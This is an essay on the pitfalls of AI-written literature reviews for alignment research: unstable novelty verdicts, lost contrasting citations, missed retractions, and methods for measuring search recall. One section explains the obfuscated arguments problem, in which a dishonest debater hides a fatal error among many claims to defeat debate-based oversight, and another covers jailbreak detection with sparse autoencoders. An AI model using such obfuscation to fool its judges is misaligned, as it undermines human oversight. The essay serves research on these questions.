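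Both errors occur, though it isn't clear which is more common. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) notes that embedding-based methods mostly measure surface similarity, and finds that the reasons language models write about novelty are systematically inconsistent with their verdicts. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), which introduces a set of 1,381 ideas with expert judgments, cites work in which automated checks were misled by small differences in wording and judged well-established ideas to be novel. That mistake would make an idea look neglected when it had already been studied.

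The most thorough test mainly shows that language models' verdicts on novelty are unstable. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) used reviewers' comments to pick out clear cases among papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. The novel papers were accepted, scored in the top tenth of their area, and had most reviewers praising their originality and none disputing it. The others were rejected, scored in the bottom tenth, and had the opposite comments. Six language models then judged the abstracts, with numerical results and similar clues removed.

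These are the scores of five of the models when they judged one human-written idea at a time, with 100 as a perfect score:

| Model | Standard set-up | With five related abstracts | With less reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.2 | 72.8 | 70.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.7 | 76.4 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.4 | 66.7 | 64.1 |

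Giving the models related papers helped two of them and made no clear difference to the other three. GPT-5.4 did better when it reasoned less. The score averages performance on novel and unoriginal ideas, so it doesn't show whether the models more often mistake unoriginal ideas for novel ones or the reverse. All the models predate the reviews, which kept the answers out of their training data. Newer models may do better, but not necessarily, since GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.1 in the standard set-up.

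The prompt's wording mattered far more when the models chose the more novel of two ideas. Telling a model that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs and shift its accuracy by over 50 percentage points. Ties counted as wrong answers, so they may explain part of the shift in accuracy. Even so, the pairs were meant to be easy, and most ideas a researcher wants to check will be less clear-cut. Two specialist novelty checkers also did worse than the cheapest ordinary model with a simple prompt. A researcher who asks a chatbot once whether an idea is new should probably give its verdict very little weight and read the closest papers the chatbot names.

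Novelty judgments can also mislead when they are correct. Sternlicht and colleagues asked whether an idea was original enough for a leading conference, and a straightforward combination of known methods would fail that test even if nobody had tried it. Suppose a researcher wants to apply a known training method to a newer model and run a known test for deception. A novelty check may correctly rate this as unoriginal, and the researcher may take that to mean someone has already done it. Independent replications are unoriginal by definition, so a field that chose its projects for novelty would leave many of its best-known results untested.

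## How an alignment idea comes to look refuted

Refuting a claim means showing that it is false under its stated conditions. Suppose a team claims that its test catches 90% of the lies a particular model tells in answer to a particular set of questions. If other researchers run the test on the same model and questions and it catches only 40%, they have refuted the claim. Few events in alignment research meet that standard, but several other kinds can look much like refutations in a summary.

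The test might instead fail when applied to a different model. This failed application weakens the case for using the test widely, but the original claim may still be true. Or a critic may show that the model can beat the test by giving very long answers, and the team may then change the test to deal with them. The criticism was right about the old version, but the new version addresses it. Researchers may also lose interest, which adds no evidence about the test. Someone summarizing any of these four outcomes in one sentence could write that the method turned out to have problems.

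A refuted claim can therefore still look sound, and a viable idea can look refuted. The second error is probably harder to correct. People who wrongly believe that a method works will use it, and some may notice that it doesn't, but those who wrongly believe that it failed won't use it and so have little chance of finding out.

### Models write fewer contrasting citations

Researchers record many of their disagreements with earlier work in contrasting citations. If AI tools write fewer of these, refuted claims may look sound for longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, tested whether they do, using 1,746 papers from three leading language-processing conferences in 2025. They removed nearly 64,000 citation sentences, one at a time, and asked six language models to fill each gap with a sentence citing the same number of real papers. The models saw the sentences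 on either side of the gap, the section heading, and the paper's title, conference and year. The papers came out after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorized the originals. Another model then sorted the old and new sentences by whether they supported the cited work, contrasted with it or only mentioned it.

| Measure | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 21% | 20% to 41% |
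| Contrasting citations | 19% | 10.7% to 17.2% |
| Contrasting sentences that stayed contrasting | – | 34.6% to 50.6% |
| Contrasting sentences that became supporting | – | 12.5% to 31.1% |
| Supporting sentences that became contrasting | – | 3.6% to 7.6% |

In one case, the original sentence cited evidence that language models can't use an understanding of other people's beliefs when making decisions. GPT-5.1 filled the gap with a different paper, which it cited for the claim that such an understanding can emerge in them. Anyone relying on the new sentence would get nearly the opposite impression of the field.

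The models often had little evidence that the missing sentence was critical. People filling the same gaps would presumably lose some of the criticism too, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this. However, the models turned contrast into support much more often than the reverse, which guessing doesn't easily explain. Supporting and contrasting sentences were about equally common in the human-written text, so a neutral guesser should make both errors about equally often.

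With the removed sentence still hidden, GPT-5.1 was given the rest of the paragraph and the paper's abstract. Its share of contrasting citations stayed at 10% to 11%, and letting it search the web made no real difference either. In that sample, a third of the human-written citations were contrasting, because the researchers had picked equal numbers of each type. The shift doesn't seem to come from how the AI judge labels citations, since three people who labelled a small sample also found it. By their majority vote, contrasting citations fell from 26% to 18% when GPT-5.1 rewrote the sentences, and supporting ones rose from 37% to 55%.

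"Contrasting" also covers comparisons with rival methods and baselines, the older methods a new one is meant to beat. This is a bigger problem for anyone interested in refutation, because a sentence reporting that a new method scores two points higher than an old one would count without refuting anything. Language-processing papers are full of such comparisons, and the study doesn't separate them from real objections.

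The models' choice of papers may matter as much as their tone. When people wrote contrasting citations, they cited newer and less famous work than for other purposes. The models' contrasting citations were to work 1.6 to 3.3 years older than people's. Part of this gap comes from the age of the models' training data, but when the researchers compared only works from before 2024, the gap was still largest for contrasting citations. A rebuttal has to come after the work it rebuts, so a preference for older papers makes rebuttals easier to miss.

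Criticism of an idea is most easily lost when it comes from only one published critic. GPT-5.1 kept the contrast in about 45% of cases. If that rate carried over to drafting a literature review, which nobody has tested here, a lone objection would lose its critical tone about 55% of the time. Five separate objections would all lose it only about 5% of the time, if the losses were independent.

### Retracted papers in AI answers

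Journals retract articles when serious problems come to light after publication. A retraction isn't the same as a refutation, because a plagiarized paper can have true findings and journals rarely retract a paper just because its result failed to replicate. But retractions are public, and a paper either has been retracted or hasn't, so they are an easy way to test a search tool. A tool that misses retractions will probably also miss a rebuttal that appears only in another paper.

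Models are bad at recalling whether an article has been retracted. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 articles that journals had retracted before October 2023. These articles had attracted a lot of attention online, so the models had a good chance of learning about the retractions in training. The models still described 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. They often explained that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that they relied on the text they were given rather than on anything they had learned.

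Tools with a search function could check whether a paper has been retracted, but in 2025 many didn't. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes a test with questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Elicit cited five of them, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without a warning. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, and two months later it cited only five. Missing data evidently causes a good part of the problem, and companies can fix that.

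In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted articles between June and September 2025. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight articles. Three tools built for research (Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS) did not do so for any article. A tool that called an article "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction got no credit. The researchers used the July version of Consensus, so its result may not reflect the new data.

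General web search seems to help catch well-known retractions, perhaps because it finds news and discussion as well as papers. Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* describes a test in which web-based deep-research tools flagged a widely reported retraction, while scite's assistant, SciSpace and Undermind summarized the retracted paper without a warning.

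A tool may cite little retracted work even if it doesn't check for retractions. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested chatbots with 93 questions based on retracted papers about stem cells. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted work, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek based only one. But ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind each question, so DeepSeek may not have found most of the papers.

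Chatbots can also make sound work look discredited. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers. The list contained 50 retracted papers by the anaesthesiologist Joachim Boldt, 50 of his papers that had not been retracted, and 32 by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged as retracted almost 18% of Boldt's other papers and about 4.5% of those by his namesakes. On those averages, at least 29% of the papers a chatbot flagged had not been retracted.

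Thelwall's models, by contrast, wrongly reported a retraction in only about 0.1% of their answers about ordinary articles. The chatbots in Metze's study apparently based their answers about papers partly on the author's reputation. A research idea could be misjudged in a similar way if people associate it with a better-known idea that failed.

Most refuted claims never lead to a retraction. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, gives the example of ego depletion, the theory that using self-control leaves people with less of it for a while. A large replication by many laboratories found little support for it in 2016, but the earlier papers and reviews are still available and consistently support it. An AI system that retrieved only those could propose ego depletion as a promising line of research. Chauhan suggests this mistake is likely, because a query about a hypothesis tends to resemble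 the abstracts that support it more than reports of null results.

Retraction databases will help alignment researchers even less, because a correction in their field may appear as a new preprint version, a footnote or a comment under a forum post. Two cases show how hard it can be to tell from such records whether an idea has been refuted.

### Debate and the obfuscated arguments problem

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using debate to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems argue about an answer, breaking the question into smaller claims until they reach one that a human judge can check. The researchers proved that a judge with limited abilities can settle very hard questions this way, assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power and so can always find the flaw in a false argument.

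In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that in tests with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose the dishonest debater splits a false claim into 100 technical claims, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may be sure there is an error, but has only a 1% chance of finding it by picking a claim at random. The judge can't reject every argument like this, because a correct one may look the same.

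Barnes and Christiano had no fix and thought the problem might be an important "quantitative limitation" on debate. The 2018 proof still held, because it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Only the hope that the same rules would work for realistic debaters on all kinds of questions had failed.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem in 2024 by making debaters write out their whole argument in a form that people could check, but this works for fewer kinds of problems. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues went back to breaking questions into smaller claims, with new rules. One debater, Alice, splits her claim into smaller ones, and the other, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. If she has hidden an error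 that neither can find, Bob can give many of her claims low probabilities and win without finding the error, because she can't reliably show that any particular estimate is wrong.

Bob can also defeat a correct argument this way if it depends on a long series of uncertain steps. An honest Alice needs an argument that survives small changes in the probabilities, a property that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. Without one, she may lose even when she is right, but a dishonest Alice still loses on average.

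The main theorem in an early preprint of this paper contained an error. The definition of stability used conditional probabilities (the probability of one claim given others) instead of the probability of each claim separately. Three researchers found and fixed the mistake and became co-authors. The corrected version is dated July 2026.

The same three then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler method, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice states whether each smaller claim is true or false. Bob can either pick one to examine further or show that her argument is too fragile, in which case she loses. Suppose both sides agree that a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of those 66 at random, he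 has about a one-in-four chance of catching her. If she had said that only 50 papers supported the claim, being wrong about a single paper could change the result, and his chance might be one in 50.

Li and colleagues measure this fragility with a number ρ, which is about 4 for the claim of 66 papers and 50 for the claim of 50. If the debate goes down through d levels of smaller claims, then

P(a false claim loses) ≥ 1/ρᵈ.

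With ρ = 4 and three levels, each run of the debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. Running it 300 times would catch a false claim with a probability of about 99% and need at most 300 human judgments, whereas checking every claim at the bottom would need 99³, or about 970,000. The guarantee holds for each question separately, while the earlier method worked only on average over many questions.

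Li and colleagues also prove that any method that uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers needs a number of questions roughly proportional to ρᵈ. With ρ = 50 and three levels, that is on the order of 125,000. The obfuscated arguments problem therefore has an answer for stable arguments, but for fragile ones this result supports the pessimism of 2020, at least until someone finds a way around the assumption about human judgment. Nobody knows how many of the questions that matter for AI safety have stable arguments. Experiments provide some evidence that debate helps weaker language models judge stronger ones, but the proofs don't show that training would produce honest debaters in practice.

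A summary's verdict on debate depends heavily on the latest source it covers:

| Latest source | Likely verdict | What the reader misses |
|---|---|---|
| The 2018 proposal | People can use debate to judge very hard questions | The proof assumes unlimited computing power |
| Barnes and Christiano, 2020 | Dishonest debaters can win and there is no fix | All the later methods |
| Early preprint of Brown-Cohen and colleagues | The problem is solved for stable arguments | The main theorem has an error |
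| Corrected version, July 2026 | The solution holds on average for stable arguments | A stronger guarantee and a proof of its limits |
| Li and colleagues, October 2026 | Stable arguments can work, but fragile ones need far more checking | Whether real questions have stable arguments |

A newcomer can easily make the mistake of stopping in 2020. BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, one of a series of audio readings from BlueDot's courses, presents the 2020 post, including its statement that there is no fix. A student who asked an AI tool to summarize only that reading could get an accurate summary and still come away with an outdated view of debate.

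Mixing versions causes other mistakes. A reference to the 2025 paper could mean the early preprint or the corrected text. A tool that combined the old definition of stability with the new theorem would describe a result that nobody has proved. One that picked up the footnote about the error but not the correction could report that the answer to the obfuscated arguments problem had failed. Relying on the title alone would overstate the result, because the title refers to avoiding obfuscation, while the abstract describes only mitigating it under certain assumptions.

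### Sparse autoencoders

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and a single number can contribute to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rebuild each list from a few "latents" out of a much larger set. Ideally, each latent would stand for one recognizable concept. The most ambitious hope was that SAEs would give a complete and accurate list of the concepts a model uses. A more modest hope was that they would help researchers form ideas about why a model behaves as it does.

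In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs were useful for detecting harmful requests. They trained detectors on the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, and tried them on different sets of requests, some with jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's safety training) that the detectors hadn't seen. A linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity directly, was almost perfect. A detector with only one SAE latent couldn't fit the training examples. One with about 20 latents could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new requests. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

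The team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority because of these and other results. But Smith and colleagues also wrote that they expected SAEs to remain useful in some situations and would keep them in their toolkit. SAEs had helped them notice that harmful and harmless prompts in their data were formatted differently, for example in whether they ended with brackets, so a detector could have learned the formatting instead of harmful intent. In the DeepMind case, then, an application failed and the team lost some interest in SAEs.

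The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the test didn't measure how well SAEs find concepts. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce a better detector, because a classifier that relies on a few readable concepts won't necessarily work better on new data. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind authors, replied that he had also relied on several other failed applications and on known defects in SAEs, and that such a large gap suggested the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts. Marks accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model's concepts should now be much less optimistic.

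Both have a point. The detection test is good evidence that these SAEs were the wrong tool for that job. It is weaker evidence about why, since Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. But they also found that linear probes did worse on the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity, so the SAE was apparently losing some relevant information.

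*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simple methods could match SAEs, including at finding misleading patterns in data, the use that had worked for DeepMind. The paper didn't rule out other uses. These two negative results aren't fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the more ambitious hope directly, using artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four types of SAE tested recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, while explaining about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE can evidently rebuild a model's activity fairly well without finding the features that produced it. Real language models may differ from the artificial data, but this result is stronger evidence against the ambitious claim than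 a failure to detect harmful requests.

Current SAEs probably don't provide a complete list of a model's true concepts, and they have lost to simpler methods at several practical tasks. But they may still be useful for exploring a model and suggesting what to test next, so in 2026 it would be wrong to call them either working or refuted. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the work by Kantamneni and colleagues, also leaves open the possibility that a future form of SAE will do better.

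A summary based only on papers that predate these results could easily present SAEs as a reliable way to read a model's concepts. One that stopped at DeepMind's announcement might state that a leading laboratory had abandoned them because they don't work. In the same post, Kantamneni and Engels describe their results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier. A tool that treated the early post and the finished paper as separate studies might report mixed evidence, when the same researchers had looked more closely and changed their minds.

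Marks's objection is especially easy to overlook because it appears in a comment under the DeepMind post. A tool that searches only papers would miss both the post and the comment. A tool that reads only the summary at the top of the post would find the negative result but not the argument over what it means.

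## How to test an AI-written picture of the literature

A reader who already knows about Marks's comment under the DeepMind post can test whether an AI tool finds it, which can't be determined just by reading the tool's review of sparse autoencoders. Repeating the test with a longer list of known works gives a rough measure of the tool's recall. Readers can also check for missing criticism and for papers that the tool has misread.

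### Known works

In a known-item test, a researcher lists relevant works before searching, runs the search as planned and counts how many of the listed works the tool names. For a search on debate, the list might include the 2018 proposal, Barnes and Christiano's 2020 post and the corrected 2026 version of the paper on prover-estimator debate.

If the list has 12 papers and eight forum posts, and the tool finds 12 of the 20 works, its recall seems to be 60%, although with so few works the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The breakdown by type can be more useful than the total. If the tool found 11 of the papers but only one of the posts, the reader knows to search the forums separately. The measured recall can also be used in the formula for empty searches.

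Looking up each missed work by title shows whether the index lacks it or the query missed it. Lau and Golder's *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (2025) found that Elicit missed 91 of the works in four published reviews. Semantic Scholar, the database Elicit searches, contained 76 of the 91, so a different query might have found most of the missing works.

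Famous works are usually the easiest to find, so testing a tool only on famous works will make it look better than it is. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots medical questions based on 20 reviews from Cochrane, an organization known for rigorous medical reviews. Studies that at least one chatbot cited had a median of 195 participants and 5.5 citations a year, compared with 97 participants and 2.3 citations for studies that none of them cited. A fair test list therefore needs some obscure works, which a colleague or the comments under a forum post might supply.

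Taking the list from a published review is risky, because the tool may find the review and copy its references. Liu and colleagues told the chatbots to use only original studies, but 66 of Claude's 240 responses still mentioned a Cochrane review, and 11 of those mentioned the review the question was based on.

A test should count only the works that the tool names. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked five AI tools for articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. An earlier review had identified 102 such articles. Gemini's deep-research mode reported 35 but named only 16, so nobody could check the other 19.

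The same study shows that a tool can miss articles that are free to read. Claude Code at first found none of the 11 articles in American Meteorological Society journals because the society's website blocked its automated requests, even though the journals' articles are free to read a year after publication. A tool may also be unable to open forum posts, which are free to read too.

### Estimating what neither search found

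A known-item test can't count works that the reader has never heard of. Two separate searches can provide an estimate of these, using a method that biologists use to count animals. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to an 1896 estimate of fish numbers. If one tool finds a relevant works, another finds b, and s works are on both lists, then

total ≈ a × b / s.

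If tool A finds 40 works and tool B finds 30, with 20 in common, B has found half of A's works. B has presumably found about half of all the works, so there are about 60 in total. The tools found 50 between them, so about 10 are missing. Estimates from numbers this small are rough. A more careful formula from Webster and Kemp, (a − s + 1)(b − s + 1)/(s − 2), where a and b are the numbers of works each tool found and s is the number in common, gives an average of about 13 missing works, with a standard deviation of about 7.

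The method assumes that every work is equally likely to turn up, but language models tend to return the same papers. If the topic really has 200 works and both tools mostly return the famous ones, A might still find 40 and B 30, but with 28 in common. The estimated total would then fall to 43. Together the tools have found 42 works, so only one seems to be missing, when 158 are. B found 70% of A's works but only 15% of all of them, so A's list was a poor sample of the literature.

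The estimate can work when the searches are reasonably independent. Loe and Jensen (2015), in *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture*, applied it to two 2007 reviews of research on finding communities in networks, then compared the result with a much longer 2010 review. The last two rows below apply the formula to results from AI tools, first with Liu and colleagues' counts and then with a search for 11 papers on video summarization in *ScholarQuest* (2026), a test of search agents.

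| Source of the counts | Searches | Found by each | Shared | Estimated missing | Actually missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loe and Jensen | Two human-written reviews | 43 and 55 | 20 | 40 | About 34 |
| Liu and colleagues | Claude and ChatGPT | 236 and 303 | 212 | 10 | 115 |
| *ScholarQuest* | Two search agents | 8 and 7 | 7 | 0 | 3 |

The success in the first row is a little less impressive than it looks, because the 2010 review shares an author with one of the earlier two. But the AI tools' estimates are much further off. The two agents missed the same three papers, which made their search look complete.

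A third tool, Chao's estimator, helps somewhat and can handle several searchers. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) proposes a rule for ending a search based on it. In its simplest form, the estimated number of missing works is f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of works that only one searcher found and f₂ is the number that exactly two found. For Liu and colleagues' three chatbots, f₁ is 105 and f₂ is 116, which gives about 48 missing studies, compared with a true number of 114.

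The estimate can also be much too high. If A searches journals and B searches forums, they might share only three works, which would raise the estimated total to 400. Irrelevant works on either list also inflate the estimate, as does counting a preprint and the forum post about it as different works. A large estimate is a reason to find out why the lists differ. A small estimate from two chatbots is not reassuring, and a colleague's reading list would probably make a better second search than another chatbot.

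### Other vocabularies and citation trails

Searching again in different words can find some of the missing works. In *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026), AI-written searches found an average of 62% of the studies in 81 medical reviews, but 18 of the searches found none. A better prompt for identifying the main parts of each research question raised the average to 87% and reduced the number of searches that found none to three.

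Slightly rewording a question may not be enough to test an AI tool's answer. Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, put cardiology questions to four AI tools in four wordings and found no significant effect of wording. However, the versions mostly kept the same technical terms and changed phrases such as "how effective" to "clinical benefit". An alignment researcher looking for work on scalable oversight also needs to try terms from other research communities, such as "accountability". One way to find them is to take words from the title and abstract of a relevant paper from such a community.

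AI search can do part of this work. *Searching smarter, not harder*, a case study of two AI tools, reports that the tools found relevant studies that lacked the expected key terms. But to know which terms a tool has covered, a researcher still has to search with the other terms and count the new relevant works that appear.

Following citations depends less on vocabulary than searching does. A paper's reference list leads to older work, and the later papers that cite it lead to replications and criticism. By following reference lists, the deep-research system in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* found over 80% of the works cited by 250 computer-science papers, but it needed about 10,000 candidates per paper. The best version's top 100 results contained only 22% of the cited works, so somebody who reads a single page of results misses most of the benefit.

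In the *ScholarQuest* example, the best agent found nine of the 11 papers with its first four searches and the other two by following citations. But citation databases often don't record links between forum posts, so a researcher following up a post may have to read its comments and search the forum for later posts that mention it.

Asking an agent for everything its searches returned can also reveal papers it found but left out of its report. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a test of how well agents find papers that inspired later research, documented such omissions in several searches. In one case, a deep-research agent's search results listed two target papers first and fifth, but the agent included neither in its final ranking. Checking the full results recovers only some of the missed papers, since about half of the target papers appeared in none of an agent's searches.

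### Searching for criticism

Researchers should search separately for criticism by combining the method's name and any older names with terms such as "fails", "counterexample", "limitations" and "replication". The known-item list should also include at least a few objections, such as Marks's comment.

Some products label citations by purpose. UBC Wiki's *Artificial intelligence (AI) Search Tools Used in Literature Reviews and Comprehensive Searching*, a librarian's guide to studies of these tools, notes that scite marks supporting and opposing citations. These labels can help a reader decide what to open first, but an objection in a forum comment may have no label because the tool never indexed it.

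An AI tool asked to criticize a method will usually produce objections, however sound the method is. Each objection still has to meet the standard for a refutation. Researchers can compare the answer with the tool's answer to the same question about a method that clearly works. If both are equally damning, their tone is little evidence against the first method.

Telling a tool to be cautious about agreement isn't enough either. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools all 102 articles and told them not to call anything a consensus unless the articles showed it. One still wrote of "absolute consensus", which both expert reviewers thought was an overstatement.

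### Checking the summary against the works

Even a complete list of papers can lead to a wrong account of them. When Al Kalbani and colleagues used the three tools to sort the articles, all three correctly identified the 18 that discussed the weather pattern in some depth. But they also gave that label to 40% to 79% of the 84 articles that mentioned it only in passing.

These errors are easier to find in a table with one row per work, giving the claim, the type of evidence, and a quotation with its page number. Codex and Claude Code quoted accurately in every row that had a quotation, while NotebookLM changed the wording in seven of 101. In its written review, NotebookLM also attributed a sentence to an article when it came from a referee's comment on the manuscript.

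A reader can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of claims. If 20 randomly chosen claims are all correct, the reader can be about 95% confident that fewer than 14% of all the claims are wrong. That is good enough for a rough overview, but a decision that depends on one particular claim requires checking that claim.

Checking quotations can't catch an error that the sources share. One tool described the plume as warm and moist, as several articles do, but the original 1968 definition describes warm, dry air above a moist layer. The reviewers knew the difference because one had written the earlier review and the other was an expert on storms. A newcomer would have to trace the definition back to its source or ask somebody who knows the field.

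### How much current tools find

The broadest evidence comes from a living review (one that is updated as new studies appear) funded by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026) presents the review's results for 22 search tools from 18 studies. The table compares these results with those of individual tests. Precision is the share of a tool's results that were relevant.

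| Evaluation | Field and date | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Evidence reviews; studies found by October 2025 | Median 17% (0% to 97%) | Median 7% (0% to 94%) |
| Lau and Golder | Public health, fertility and breast surgery; February–March 2025 | 39.5% | 41.8% |
| Di Febo and colleagues | Cardiology; August 2025–January 2026 | 42% (ChatGPT-5) | 20% to 90% |
| Liu and colleagues | Medicine; July 2026 | 17% to 63% | 52% to 69% |
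| Al Kalbani and colleagues | Meteorology; July–August 2026 | 7% to 41%; 77% and 80% with a library login | 100% for four of five tools |

The median of 17% is probably too low for the best current tools. In Liu and colleagues' test, ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 cited an average of 63% of the studies in the Cochrane review per answer, compared with 37% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 17% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Much of the difference came from the length of the lists, since ChatGPT cited about 16 studies per answer and Gemini about four. These were ordinary chats, so deep-research modes might have found more.

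Access mattered at least as much in the meteorology test. With a university library login, Codex went from 42 articles to 82 and Claude Code from 15 to 79. The login also got both tools past some websites that had blocked them, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from the subscriptions.

Lau and Golder report a precision of 41.8% for Elicit and 7.55% for the experts' searches. These figures are not directly comparable, because they calculated Elicit's after it had screened its results and the experts' before any screening. Before screening, Elicit retrieved 500 records for each review. Lau and Golder's counts imply that about 5% to 8% of those were eligible, which is close to the experts' figure.

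The experts' recall of 94.5% is also a generous estimate, because it counts as missed only the 11 eligible works that Elicit found and they didn't. *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* gives a better idea of the limits of expert searching. Even with Embase, MEDLINE and Google Scholar together, a third of reviews would miss more than 5% of the references that their full database searches found.

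None of these evaluations covers alignment or any other field that publishes heavily on forums. Most of the roughly 40 papers in UBC Wiki's guide are about health, with a few on subjects such as law and e-commerce. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* comes closer because it covers computer science, but it excluded citations to anything outside arXiv. Alignment researchers might get better results than the meteorologists did because much of their literature is free to read, but they might get worse results if a tool doesn't index forum posts. For now, they can only find out by running a known-item test.

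### What to report

A claim that nobody has tried an idea is hard to judge without knowing where and when someone searched for it. Databases can change without notice, as *What has preclinical systematic review ever done for us?* points out, so the same search may give different results later. Systematic reviews therefore report their databases, search terms and dates. *GUEST* (2026), a set of guidelines on generative AI in systematic reviews, adds to this list the name of the AI tool and details of how the reviewers used it.

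*Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages*, a review that used Elicit, reports that for a search dated 31 July 2026 the tool ranked 5,000 records, passed 20 to the next stage and proposed three for inclusion. One author then went through all 20. A reader can tell from these counts that no person looked at the other 4,980.

An alignment researcher could do much the same in two sentences. They could replace the claim that an idea is neglected with a report that searches of arXiv, Google Scholar, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum on a certain date, under four names for the idea, found no test of it on a current model. They could then add that the same searches found 14 of 18 known works, and list the four they missed.

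### When checking is worth the time

Full checking can easily use up the time that AI saves. According to Lau and Golder, Elicit has claimed to save 16 hours per review, but reading 50 papers for 20 minutes each would take nearly 17 hours.

A check is worth doing if it takes fewer than p × d × L hours, where p is the chance that the AI-written account is wrong about something a decision depends on, d is the chance that the check would reveal the mistake, and L is the number of hours that acting on the mistake would waste. If p is 0.2 and d is 0.5, it is worth spending up to 100 hours on a check when a mistake would waste a six-month project of 1,000 hours, but only up to 30 minutes when it would waste five hours.

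The full set of checks is worth doing before dropping a line of work or funding a supposed gap, because a mistake could waste months of work and may never be noticed. It makes sense to start with the known-item test and a search for criticism, which may take less than an hour, and then email one or two people who have worked on the topic. If the tool misses most of the known works, there is little point in carefully checking the rest of its account before running a better search.

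Someone who wants an introduction to a topic or a few papers to read can skip most of these checks, as long as they open the papers before relying on them. The same is true of someone whose idea takes an afternoon to test, because running the experiment may be quicker than establishing that nobody has done it, and will produce a replication if somebody has.
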